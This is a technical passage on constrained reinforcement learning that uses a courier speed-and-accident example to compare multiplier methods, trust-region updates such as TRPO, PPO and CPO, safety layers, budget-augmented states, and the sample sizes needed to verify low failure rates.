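With β = 200, which matches k = 100, the courier's first solution has an accident rate of 0.062. Lu and colleagues then raise λ by β/2 times the violation, from 0 to 2.22. The next three solutions have rates of 0.051, 0.046 and 0.043. Each round halves the violation without increasing β, which avoids the steep slopes that a very large k creates and the tiny steps they require.

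The quadratic term also breaks the tie between policies at λ = 4.44 and makes p = 1/3 the only maximum. The drawback is an extra loop, since every change in λ requires another round of policy training.

### Making the multiplier leak

A simpler change is to make λ decay a little at every update. C-PG, the constrained policy-gradient method of Montenegro and colleagues, does this by changing the multiplier's update to

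λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d − ωλ))

where ω is a small positive number. Old violations now fade from the sum. With ω = 0.005 and η = 50, each update shrinks the courier's swings by about 13 per cent.

However, λ can stay constant only if the violation equals ωλ, so the courier settles at an accident rate of 0.04 + 0.005 × 4.44 ≈ 0.062. The quadratic penalty gives the same rate, and Montenegro and colleagues prove that, in general, the leaking multiplier is equivalent to a quadratic penalty with k = 1/(2ω) if λ adjusts fully to each policy. Reducing ω brings the solution closer to the limit but weakens the damping. Alternatively, the designer can train with a stricter limit than the one that has to hold, which allows C-PG to meet the original limit without a change to the algorithm.

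### Solving for the multiplier on each batch

All these rules change λ step by step. Calculating the best λ directly for a fixed policy is useless with the ordinary Lagrangian. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this λ is zero if the cost is under the limit and the largest allowed value if it is over. A courier at 0.039 would get no penalty, and one at 0.041 would get the maximum.

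Yu and colleagues change the multiplier's objective so that the answer varies smoothly with the cost. Their method, SDLA, uses the returns and costs from the latest batch and finds the λ that satisfies

λ = β·[J_C + m(λ) − d]₊

up to a maximum value. Here β controls how strongly λ responds, and m(λ) is a second average of cost that gives more weight to rollouts with a high penalised return. A parameter τ controls how unequal these weights are. Since m depends on λ, the program finds the solution with a ternary search, which repeatedly discards a third of the remaining interval. This takes about 15 rounds of simple arithmetic and no new rollouts, and λ no longer needs a step size.

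Because the formula adds a second average of cost, the penalty starts before the policy reaches the limit. With τ = 10, it would start for the courier at an accident rate of about 0.02. His final accident rate then depends on β. It is exactly 0.04 if β is 167, about 0.051 if β is 100, and about 0.033 if β is 300. Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA reaches the best policy if β has the right value, but the formula for that value contains the optimal multiplier, which the designer does not know. Their convergence theorem, which covers policies with a separate probability for each state and action, also limits how strongly λ can respond. SDLA removes the multiplier's step size but adds two other settings.

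### Why a guarantee for the average is not enough

Most early convergence guarantees for primal-dual methods cover the average of all the policies met during training. This average can meet the limit while the policies keep swinging, because each update adds η times the violation to λ. After T updates, starting from λ = 0, the average violation is therefore at most λ/(ηT). In the courier's run, λ is 3.40 after 18 updates, so his average accident rate has been 3.40/(50 × 18) ≈ 0.004 over the limit. After 1,000 updates the excess is below 0.0002, although p is still moving between 0 and 0.67.

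To use this guarantee, developers must store every network and draw one at random before each run. Lu and colleagues object to the memory this requires, and also object on safety grounds, since the limit holds only on average over the draw. A company that draws one network and installs it everywhere could be far over the limit throughout its fleet. Developers usually deploy the final network instead, but the guarantee does not apply to it.

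Some older proofs cover the final policy, but only in the limit of infinitely many updates. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* objects that such results allow arbitrarily slow convergence and any amount of overshoot along the way. The proofs also often require λ to change much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that this can mean many unsafe updates before the penalty takes full effect.

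### What researchers have proved about the final policy

The main obstacle is again the tie at λ = 4.44, because the courier's policy may not converge even if λ converges to exactly this value. The newer methods slightly change the problem so that each λ has a single best policy.

One way is to reward randomness. If the courier receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of his policy, his best response to a given λ is

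p = 1/(1 + e^(−(0.4 − 0.09λ)/τ))

With τ = 0.1, p = 1/3 is the best response only when λ = 5.21, so the policy settles at p = 1/3 once λ settles at 5.21. A smaller bonus distorts the problem less but makes the policy more sensitive to λ. An error of 0.1 in λ moves the courier's p by about 0.02 when τ = 0.1 and by about 0.2 when τ = 0.01. This sensitivity is one reason the number of updates grows quickly as the permitted error ε shrinks.

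*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, by Ding, Zhang and colleagues, gives two methods that update the policy and λ at the same time and with the same step size. The first, RPG-PD, combines an entropy bonus with a leaking multiplier and keeps every action's probability above a small minimum. The second, OPG-PD, uses the optimistic gradient method for both the policy and λ, which makes the entropy bonus and the leak unnecessary. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per update, but that factor depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily close to 1.

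C-PG leaves out the entropy bonus and relies on an assumption called *gradient domination*, which requires the gradient to be large whenever the policy is far from the best one for the current λ, so training cannot stall at a bad policy. The logistic courier shows how the assumption can fail. At λ = 0 his best policy is to always ride fast, and the ratio of the gradient to the remaining improvement is exactly p. If p is 0.001, the gradient is tiny even though almost all of the improvement remains. A guarantee that covers every p would therefore have an infinite constant.

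In return, C-PG's theorem allows continuous states and actions, several constraints, and gradients estimated from samples, provided the estimates are unbiased and have bounded variance. Under the weakest form of gradient domination, C-PG needs on the order of 1/ε² updates with exact gradients and about 1/ε⁶ with a single rollout per update. Wolf and colleagues proved the same 1/ε⁶ order for a fixed quadratic penalty, in a somewhat different setting. This match is less surprising given that a leaking multiplier amounts to such a penalty.

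The strongest results for exact updates come from Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. They start from *dual descent*, which nearly solves the policy problem, with an entropy bonus, before each change to λ. Then they ask how much of this inner training is necessary. If λ changes only slightly, so does the best policy, so a few updates from the previous policy are enough.

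If the policy starts out well trained and is updated K times for each change in λ, the total number of updates grows as (1/ε)^(2 + 3/2^K). The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3, and it approaches 2 as K grows. With K = 1, the method differs from an ordinary primal-dual method only at the end, when it freezes λ and trains the policy once more against that fixed value. This last step works only because the entropy bonus has removed the tie.

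The table compares these guarantees, leaving out logarithmic factors except where the whole rate is logarithmic. The augmented Lagrangian's exponent comes from its two nested loops. The outer loop needs about 1/ε² changes in λ, and the inner loop takes about t² policy updates for the t-th change.

| Method | Growth with 1/ε | Gradients | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ | Exact | One constraint; training can start in any state |
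| OPG-PD | log(1/ε) | Exact | As for RPG-PD; constants may be unbounded |
| C-PG | 1/ε to 1/ε² | Exact | Gradient domination |
| C-PG | 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε⁶ | Sampled | Gradient domination; unbiased estimates |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | Exact | Training can start in any state |
| Dual descent | 1/ε² | Exact | Some policy strictly within every limit |
| Primal-dual, K = 1 | 1/ε^3.5 | Exact | As for dual descent |

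The condition that training can start in any state is strong. A walking robot would have to begin rollouts in every position it could reach, including mid-fall. Much of the October paper's contribution is dropping this condition.

Only the sampled C-PG row counts rollouts. The other rows count updates that use exact values, and approximating each update would take many rollouts. If an accuracy of ε were enough, each update would need about 1/ε² rollouts, so 1/ε^3.5 updates would need about 1/ε^5.5 rollouts. The proof may well require greater accuracy, and therefore more rollouts. The advantage over C-PG's 1/ε⁶ is therefore much smaller than it looks in the table, if it exists at all.

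Except for C-PG's, these rates apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, where the policy has a separate probability for each state-action pair. Some also extend to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of given features, but only if the features keep the approximation error very small. The augmented Lagrangian's guarantee allows an error of order ε¹⁶, which is practically zero for ε = 0.1, while the October paper allows ε⁴. C-PG's theorem can in principle cover neural networks, but gradient domination is hard to verify for them.

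Lu and colleagues tested the October method on a problem much like the courier's, with two actions and one constraint. An ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating, while theirs, with K = 1, converged to the best policy within the limit. They have not yet tried it on large control tasks. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced C-PG, leaves open the related problem of achieving the same rates without a gap between the sizes of the policy and multiplier steps. To reach an error of ε, C-PG must make its policy steps smaller than its multiplier steps by a factor of about ε².

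## Methods that enforce the limit at every update or every action

A Lagrange multiplier mostly reacts to violations that have already happened, so many policies can exceed the limit during training even if the final one does not. This is harmless in a simulator but not on real roads. Other methods restrict how far each update can change the policy, choose only updates that keep the estimated cost within its limit, or block individual actions.

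### Limiting how far an update can go

The first of these limits had nothing to do with accidents. A gradient estimate is reliable only near the policy that produced the rollouts, and one oversized update can ruin a neural network policy, which then collects poor data for the next update. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), therefore limit the change in the policy's action probabilities. They measure this change with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for a courier who goes from p to q is

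D = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero if q = p and grows roughly with the square of the change. Under a limit of 0.01, the value used in TRPO's robot experiments, one update can move the courier's p from 1/3 to about 0.40, or from 0.01 to 0.031. These changes correspond to steps of 0.3 and 1.2 in θ, so the limit allows larger parameter steps where θ has less effect on behaviour.

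Within this *trust region*, TRPO maximises a *surrogate* for the new policy's value. The surrogate combines the new policy's action probabilities with the states that the old policy visited. It correctly includes the effect of the first action on which the policies differ but omits the effect of later differences in the same run, so its error is small when the policies rarely differ.

The original proof of improvement used a penalty. It showed that if the advantages are exact and each update maximises the surrogate minus C times the largest divergence in any state, the true value never falls. But C is 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest advantage, which is very large for long tasks. For a courier whose deliveries never end, with γ = 0.99 and p = 1/3, C is about 10,600 and one update raises p by only 0.0008.

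A smaller coefficient would allow larger steps, but Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose one that worked reliably, so they capped the divergence instead. They also applied the cap to the average divergence over states, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. The proof does not cover either change. In tests on simulated robots, TRPO solved all four tasks, while a version with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on the two easier ones but never learned to hop or walk forwards, even with the best of the step sizes tried, which were a factor of three apart.

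TRPO needs second derivatives of the divergence, and it does not work with networks that contain random noise or share weights between the policy and the critic. Two years after TRPO, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which needs only ordinary gradients. Its clipped objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it is a lower bound on the surrogate. The objective is not generally a lower bound on the policy's true value, and *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that the argument for guaranteed improvement no longer applies.

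Clipping does not strictly limit the change either, and *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) calls it a heuristic constraint. In the earlier example with ε = 0.2, one batch can still raise the courier's probability of riding fast from p = 1/3 to 0.47, which is 1.4 times its old value. The divergence is then 0.037, almost four times a TRPO limit of 0.01.

The 2017 paper also tests a penalty on the divergence whose coefficient adapts. After each update, the coefficient doubles if the divergence was more than 1.5 times a target and halves if it was less than two thirds of it. The paper compares the methods on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping scored 0.82, the adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With no limit, the score was −0.39, so having some limit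 mattered much more than which kind it was. Fixed coefficients from 0.3 to 10 all scored between 0.62 and 0.72, so a fixed penalty was less fragile here than in the TRPO experiments.

### Projection against penalty in 2026

In *Simple Flow Gradient*, Tang, He and colleagues (November 2026) compare a projection with a penalty for the same purpose. They start with policies that have learned to control robot arms by imitating demonstrations, and improve them by following a critic's gradient. In a tool-hanging task, moving the parameters along this gradient by 0.01% of their overall size halved the success rate.

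They therefore measure an update by how much it changes the robot's actions in 256 fixed test cases. At the end of each episode, they scale the whole update back until the typical change is 0.01. The comparison included a penalty on the squared change in actions and a cap on how far the parameters move, both calibrated to start with about the same step size. Scores run from 0 to 1, and "early" means the first 300,000 steps.

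| Limit on change | Early score, tool task | Early score, three tasks | Final score, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Penalty | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Cap on parameter distance | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.96 |

The final scores are nearly identical, even without a limit. The methods differ during training, but the projection's advantage over the penalty comes entirely from the tool task. The penalty had the better early score on the other two tasks. It had only one coefficient per task, so better tuning might have closed the gap. The projection's practical advantage is that a single setting kept the step at 0.01 on every task, while under the penalty the step on the tool task shrank to 0.0043 during training. The cap on parameter distance needed a different value for each task, and the change in actions still drifted to almost three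 times its target.

The projection applies only between episodes. During an episode, the robot acts with a provisional policy that can change by more than 0.01, so a physical robot could still behave badly before the correction. All the experiments were in simulation.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

An update can stay inside a trust region and still take the courier over his accident limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), add the cost limit to the problem that each update solves:

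1. Run the current policy and estimate the reward gradient g, the cost gradient b and the violation c = J_C − d, which is negative if the policy is within the limit.
2. Find the parameter change x that maximises g·x, subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½·xᵀHx ≤ δ. The matrix H describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction.
3. If no x meets both conditions, take a recovery step instead, which only reduces the cost and goes as far as the trust region allows.
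4. Shorten the step until the estimated cost and divergence of the new policy are acceptable. This is the *line search*.

Step 2 replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. With one cost limit, the problem then reduces to finding two multipliers, for which there is a formula, even if the network has thousands of parameters. The program uses an iterative method called conjugate gradients instead of inverting H, which would take too much computation.

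Suppose the courier is at p = 0.3, with an accident rate of 0.037, and δ is 0.01. The cost condition lets θ rise by at most 0.159 and the trust region lets it rise by at most 0.309, so the cost condition limits the step. Its multiplier is the ratio of the two gradients, 0.4/0.09 = 4.44. A primal-dual method may need many updates to find this number, but CPO recalculates it from each batch. CPO therefore doesn't accumulate past violations, which caused the overshoot described in the previous section.

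At p = 0.5 the accident rate is 0.055, and no step inside the trust region lowers it to the limit of 0.04. Two recovery steps take the courier to p = 0.43 and then 0.36. An ordinary update can then reach the limit, and it takes him to about p = 1/3. He exceeds the limit throughout recovery, though by less after each step.

### Where CPO's guarantee leaks

Achiam and colleagues describe their guarantee as one of near-satisfaction at each update, and several approximations separate it from a strict limit.

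The effect of the straight-line approximation is the easiest to see. The step from p = 0.3 should bring the accident rate to exactly 0.04, but p is a curved function of θ, so the courier ends up at p = 0.334 with a rate of 0.0401. The line search can correct this by, for example, halving the step, which puts him at p = 0.317, within the limit.

The line search cannot correct sampling error, because it checks the new policy against the same rollouts that produced the step. With 100 deliveries, the estimated accident rate has a standard error of about 0.02, half the limit. If the batch happens to contain few accidents, the predicted accident rate is too low and the line search can accept a policy that exceeds the limit.

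Even with perfect estimates, the surrogate ignores the change in which states the policy visits. Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For a courier with endless deliveries and γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.04 per delivery corresponds to a discounted total of 4. After a step from p = 0.3 to 1/3, the bound allows a total of 8.2, although the true total is exactly 4, since his riding speed does not affect which deliveries come next. A bound this loose gives little assurance about any particular system. It also assumes that the program solves the surrogate problem exactly, before the approximations in step 2.

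To allow for these errors, Achiam and colleagues tighten the constraint by adding to each step's cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. They retrain the model that predicts this probability at every iteration. In their experiments this almost completely offset the errors, though CPO was already close to the limit without it. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties. The robot incurred very high costs with a coefficient of 1 and never earned any reward with a coefficient of 5, much as the courier's policy switches at 4.44.

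### Projecting onto the limit and switching between goals

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang et al., 2020) splits each update into two steps. The first maximises reward within the trust region, ignoring the cost. The second moves the result to the nearest policy that meets a linear approximation of the cost limit. Nearness can be measured by the distance between parameters or the divergence between policies, and the choice can affect the final policy.

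In one update, the reward half raises the courier's p from 0.5 to 0.57 and the projection lowers it to 0.339, whereas CPO needs three updates. PCPO is faster because the projection can leave the trust region. The divergence between p = 0.5 and p = 0.339 is 0.055, more than five times δ. Without a line search, the approximation error remains, and the accident rate ends at 0.0405. The worst-case bounds that Yang and colleagues prove for reward and cost become looser the further the starting policy is over the limit.

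CRPO, a 2021 method by Xu and colleagues, checks whether the policy meets its limit and then makes an update that either increases reward or reduces cost, according to *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026). CRPO uses neither projection nor multipliers. The two-part procedure of Gaurav and colleagues works similarly when its penalty coefficient is zero.

Suppose the courier switches between reward and cost updates, each a plain gradient step in p with step size 0.1. A reward update raises p by 0.04 and a cost update lowers it by 0.009, so he averages 4.44 cost updates per reward update. This ratio equals the Lagrange multiplier. But about four fifths of his updates then start from a policy slightly over the limit, with an accident rate of up to 0.0436. Smaller steps or a slightly stricter limit would reduce the problem. Near the limit, sampling noise also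 affects which kind of update comes next.

### Replacing unsafe actions

All these methods limit an average by adjusting the policy's parameters. A *shield* works outside the policy, checking each proposed action and replacing it with a safe one if necessary. When actions are continuous, a *safety layer* can do this by moving the proposed action to the nearest permitted one.

With a limit of 0.04 on the risk of each delivery, the two-speed courier can never ride fast, and he earns 0.6. Suppose instead that he can choose any speed x between 0 and 1, with a reward of 0.6 + 0.4x and an accident risk of 0.01 + 0.09x. A safety layer then caps x at 1/3, so he earns 0.733 on every delivery. This is as much as the best random policy earns under the average limit, and every customer gets the same service. The cap works from the first day of training, however bad the policy is.

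However, the designer must know enough about the environment to set the cap. On the wet roads of the earlier example, the cap of 1/3 allows a risk of 0.057. The designer can measure the risk in rain or use a lower cap in all weather, which reduces reward on dry days.

Checking only the immediate result of an action is often not enough. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to stop. A shield that looks only a tenth of a second ahead would let the car drive to within two metres of a wall. The shield must therefore check that the car can still be kept safe after the proposed action, which requires a model of the car and usually a backup controller. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) make the related criticism that safe-learning methods from control theory often assume partial knowledge of the model and a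 policy that is safe from the start.

One way to meet these requirements is to leave safety to a component that does not learn. Achiam and colleagues cite a self-driving design by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2016) in which a neural network learns what the car should try to do, while a conventional planner chooses the path and enforces the safety constraints. Engineers can then analyse the planner without analysing the network.

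### How a safety layer can flatten the gradient

Suppose the courier's policy proposes a speed of 0.8 and the safety layer reduces it to 1/3. Proposing 0.79 or 0.81 would have the same result, so the gradient of the return with respect to the proposed speed is zero. Even if a speed of 0.2 would earn more on icy days, this gradient would not lower the proposal from 0.8.

A random policy can in principle escape, because some of the speeds it proposes may fall below the cap. But if the proposed speeds have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, fewer than two in a million fall below it. The program must calculate the score from the proposed action. Using the executed action instead biases the gradient estimate, because the policy did not choose that action with the probability the formula assumes.

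With several action dimensions, the gradient usually disappears only in some directions. Suppose the safety condition is w·a ≤ m, where a is the proposed action, w is a list of weights and m is the limit. The nearest permitted action is

a − ([w·a − m]₊ / w·w)·w

When the layer intervenes, it removes the gradient along w but keeps the gradient perpendicular to w. A robot driving diagonally into a wall can still learn how fast to move along the wall, but not how hard to push against it. A penalty on the difference between the proposed and executed actions restores a gradient along w, but adds another coefficient to choose.

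Tang and colleagues had the same problem with the ordinary limits on a robot's actions. In their training code, an action coordinate that hits its limit gets no gradient. They also tried a *straight-through* gradient, which is calculated as though there were no limit, but this worked worse. Restoring the gradient therefore does not always help, because it may point towards actions the robot cannot take.

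### Giving the policy its remaining budget

Some limits apply to a whole run, so the safety of an action depends on what has already happened. Suppose the courier has an electric bicycle with 16 units of charge for ten deliveries a day. A slow delivery uses one unit and a fast one uses three, so he can make at most three fast deliveries a day. If he rides fast at random 30 per cent of the time, he needs 16 units on average, but more than 16 on 35 per cent of days. If he can see the remaining charge and the number of deliveries left, he can ride fast exactly three times every day. Both policies have an average reward of 7.2, if we ignore battery failures.

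Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") adds the remaining budget to the state. Each run starts with the full budget, and the program subtracts the cost of every step and gives the policy the amount left. Once the total cost exceeds the budget, a fixed penalty of size n replaces the normal reward at each step. This all happens in the environment's simulation code, so almost any learning algorithm can use the method without changes.

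If the penalty n were infinite, a policy with a finite expected loss would have to stay within the budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best such policy also solves the original problem with an almost-sure limit. In practice n must be finite, though the optimal values approach those of the infinite version as n grows. The policy can then still accept some chance of overspending in exchange for more reward, as it can with any finite penalty.

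In their tests on a double pendulum, the policy behaved much as if there were no limit when the penalty was removed. When the state left out the remaining budget, the policy was too cautious, leaving part of the budget unused and doing worse at the task. On a simpler pendulum task, the budget information made little difference because all the runs started from similar positions and had spent similar amounts at each moment. Raising n to 100 reduced the number of bad runs, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 or more, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

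Because the budget is an input, the user can change it after training. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 met new limits more reliably than those trained only with a budget of 60. But on a harder navigation task, a few runs still exceeded the budget, so the trained policies did not achieve the almost-sure limit of the theory. Sauté RL does nothing to prevent violations during training, and Sootla and colleagues did not test it with more than one constraint.

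### Limiting the average excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (June 2026) object to limits on average cost because an optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with needless caution the rest of the time. They instead apply a function, called a *utility*, to the total cost of each run before averaging. In their main example, the function counts only the part of the cost that exceeds the budget. The courier who rides fast at random meets a limit of 16 units on average, but his average excess is 1.12 units a day, while a courier who plans around the remaining charge never exceeds the budget.

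Their method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), also gives the policy a running total as an input. Unlike Sauté RL, it uses a Lagrange multiplier to set the weight on overspending. The update allows a small average excess. Without this allowance, the multiplier could never fall, because an excess cannot be negative. The critic must predict the whole distribution of future costs, since the average excess depends on how much costs vary between runs.

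In a simulated driving task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared UCP with a version that limits only the average cost. That version kept its mean cost just under the budget, but many runs exceeded the budget, some with more than twice the permitted cost. UCP brought the average excess close to zero and lost relatively little reward.

An average excess still treats one overrun of ten units like ten overruns of one unit, which would be wrong if large overruns were disproportionately harmful. In the theory that UCP builds on, a policy needs only the current state and the running totals, provided the utility has a bounded slope. This condition rules out squaring the excess to give large overruns more weight. It also rules out directly limiting the chance of a run exceeding the budget, because the utility for that limit jumps from 0 to 1 at the budget.

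## How many rollouts a limit requires

A cap on the courier's speed needs no rollouts if somebody already knows the risk at every speed. The other methods have to learn the cost from rollouts, and the number they need depends on how rare the cost is and how exactly the limit must hold.

### Measuring a small rate

Under the courier's best policy, the standard deviation per delivery is 0.189 for the reward and 0.196 for the number of accidents. The averages over a batch of 100 deliveries therefore each have a standard error of about 0.02, which is 2.6 per cent of the value (0.733) but 49 per cent of the accident rate (0.04). Reducing the standard error to 10 per cent of the average takes 7 deliveries for the value and 2,400 for the accident rate.

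The indicator of an event with probability q has a standard deviation of √((1 − q)/q) times its mean. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) uses this ratio, the *relative error*, to explain why plain sampling fails for rare events. The number of rollouts needed for a given relative precision grows as 1/q. If a failure happens once in a million runs, estimating its probability with a standard error of 10 per cent of the true value takes about 100 million rollouts.

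Small batches often contain no accidents. At a rate of 0.04, 36 per cent of batches of 25 deliveries have none. Small violations of the limit take many deliveries to detect. The quadratic penalty with k = 1,000 left the courier at a rate of 0.0422, and its excess over the limit equals two standard errors only after about 31,000 deliveries. Even then, a test that requires two standard errors would miss the violation about half the time.

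If N rollouts contain no accident, the true accident rate may still be as high as about 3/N. The chance of N accident-free rollouts at rate q is (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when q is close to 3/N. So 75 deliveries without an accident show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a courier's accident rate is below 0.04. However, a courier who always rides slowly and has an accident rate of 0.01 completes 75 deliveries without an accident only 47 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million runs, a developer needs about three million runs without a failure.

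### What the noise does to an update

In the earlier primal-dual run, the courier knew his accident rate exactly. Suppose he instead measures it over 25 deliveries and keeps the multiplier's step size at η = 50. At p = 1/3 and λ = 4.44, λ should stay constant, but a batch without accidents lowers it by 2 and a batch with three raises it by 4. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that even a small error can reverse the update when the true cost is close to the limit. A smaller η spreads the error over many batches but slows the response to real violations.

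The cost gradient has a similar problem. Without a baseline, a batch with no accidents gives a cost gradient of exactly zero, because the estimator multiplies each score by the number of accidents. The value of λ then doesn't affect the policy update, which only pushes the courier to ride faster.

Batches with accidents give a very noisy gradient. With average reward and average cost as the baselines, the variance of the cost gradient per delivery is 3.6 times that of the reward gradient. The update multiplies the cost gradient by λ = 4.44, which multiplies its variance by λ², or about 20. The cost part of the update therefore has about 70 times the variance of the reward part, although the two should cancel exactly at the courier's best policy. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient's size takes 50 deliveries for the reward part and about 3,600 for the cost part.

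Even the best possible baseline removes less than 2 per cent of the variance in the cost gradient, because accidents happen by chance even at a fixed speed. A well-chosen baseline removed all the variance in the reward gradient because each speed always earns the same reward.

This problem gets worse if rarer accidents are also more serious. Lam and Meesena consider objectives that add a penalty for a rare catastrophe to an ordinary loss. If the catastrophe has probability q, its weight must be of order 1/q for the two terms to be similar in size. The variance of the weighted penalty in one run is then also about 1/q, which is a million for a one-in-a-million event.

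### Why a noisy penalty stops short of the limit

Averaging many updates removes noise only if errors in either direction are equally likely. This is not true of a quadratic penalty, because its weight, 2k·[J_C − d]₊, rises when a batch overestimates the cost but cannot fall below zero when a batch underestimates it.

Suppose the courier is exactly at the limit, with k = 1,000 and batches of 1,000 deliveries. His true violation is zero, so the weight should be zero. But the measured rate has a standard error of 0.0062, and the positive part of the error averages 0.0025. Multiplying this by 2,000 gives an average weight of 4.9. A weight of 4.44 is enough to cancel the reward gradient, so the noise alone pushes him back below the limit.

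The courier ends up at an accident rate of about 0.0395, compared with 0.0422 under exact measurements. With 10,000 deliveries per batch, the noise makes almost no difference. With 100, he stops at a rate of 0.027 and earns 0.677 instead of 0.733. The exact penalty is also sensitive to noise. Under exact measurements, a coefficient far above 4.44 did not change its solution, but with batches of 1,000 deliveries and k = 1,000, the courier slows down until fewer than one batch in 200 shows a violation, at a true rate of about 0.026.

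These figures assume that the weight and the cost gradient come from separate batches. If they come from the same batch, their errors are correlated, because a batch with unusually many accidents tends to have both a large weight and a steep cost gradient. In the example with 1,000 deliveries, this correlation adds about a fifth to the average pressure at the limit.

According to Wolf and colleagues, some earlier penalty methods deal with this problem by assuming that the constraint is known exactly, some by taking extra samples at every update, and some by carrying estimates over from one update to the next. Independent batches remove the correlation but double the number of rollouts, and they leave the bias from the penalty's corner at the limit. They would remove all the bias only for a penalty without a corner, such as one that also punishes a cost below the target.

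Running averages reduce both kinds of bias. If the courier keeps 90 per cent of the old average at each update and takes 10 per cent from the new batch, the variance falls to 1/19 of a single batch's. The noise at the limit then creates an average weight of 1.1 instead of 4.9. But the data in the average are about nine updates old, so the weight reacts late when the policy changes quickly.

A Lagrange multiplier is less vulnerable to this bias, because overestimates and underestimates of the violation cancel in its running sum unless λ reaches zero. This is an advantage over a steep penalty when batches are small. The proportional term of a PID controller reduces this advantage, because it passes each batch's noise directly into the weight.

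The logarithmic barrier fails more abruptly. With a barrier weight of 0.01, the courier's solution has an accident rate of 0.0378. If he measures it over 100 deliveries, more than half the batches contain four or more accidents, and the barrier is then undefined. Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, avoid this by joining a barrier well inside the limit to a quadratic curve that continues beyond it. They prove that noisy batches can only make the resulting constraint stricter, by at most

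variance / (2 × batch size × s)

where s is a penalty parameter that makes the curve bend more sharply as it shrinks. For a courier with batches of 100 deliveries and s = 0.1, the limit of 0.04 becomes about 0.038. The classical version of the method shrinks s towards zero, which would make this bias grow without bound. Bosák and colleagues therefore keep s above a floor and average the multipliers over updates. However, they do not prove that training reaches a feasible solution, and they give a two-parameter example in which their method and several others fail to do so.

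### When the estimated cost is too low

So far the bias has made the courier too cautious. Training can also make cost estimates too low, because it favours actions with high reward and low estimated cost, and some of those estimates are low only by luck. Suppose the courier tries ten routes 100 times each, and every route has a true accident rate of 0.04. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be 0.013 on average. If he picks that route and trusts its measured rate, he will believe he has room to ride faster.

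The same thing can happen when a critic predicts the cost of each action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as the main reason that primal-dual methods and methods such as CPO violate limits during training. It corrects the estimates by adding a cost based on a memory of past experience. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead replaces the estimated cost in the Lagrangian with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true cost is unlikely to exceed. This keeps the policy away from actions whose cost is uncertain, but the policy loses some reward if those actions turn out to be safe.

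When a biased critic is also used to set the multiplier, its bias distorts both the policy update and the multiplier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that this bias was enough to prevent safe policies from being trained in its environments, and that standard corrections did not help. Updating the multiplier from the actual total cost of each training episode solved the problem. Those totals are noisy, but the noise averages out over many episodes, while the critic's bias would have remained.

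### Testing the finished policy with a margin

A measured rate below a limit is not enough to guarantee that a policy meets it. *Seldonian algorithms*, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, build a test for this into training. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, they use one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the other to compute an upper confidence bound on its unsafe behaviour. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

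The table applies such a test to the courier, with a limit of 0.04 and 95 per cent confidence. The third column gives the true accident rate at which he would pass 95 per cent of the time, and the last column gives his value at that rate.

| Test deliveries | Most accidents allowed | True rate needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.0005 | Not achievable |
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.022 | 0.652 |
| 10,000 | 367 | 0.034 | 0.706 |
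| 100,000 | 3,897 | 0.038 | 0.724 |

The best policy within the limit has a value of 0.733. With 1,000 test deliveries, the courier gives up about 60 per cent of what he could gain over always riding slowly. With 100, he would fail the test most of the time even if he always rode slowly. A result of "no solution found" may therefore mean only that the test was too small.

The guarantee also depends on using the test data once. Even with fresh data for each policy, if a developer tests twenty policies that are all slightly over the limit, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64 per cent. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a policy that somebody else has already trained.

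### Making rare failures common

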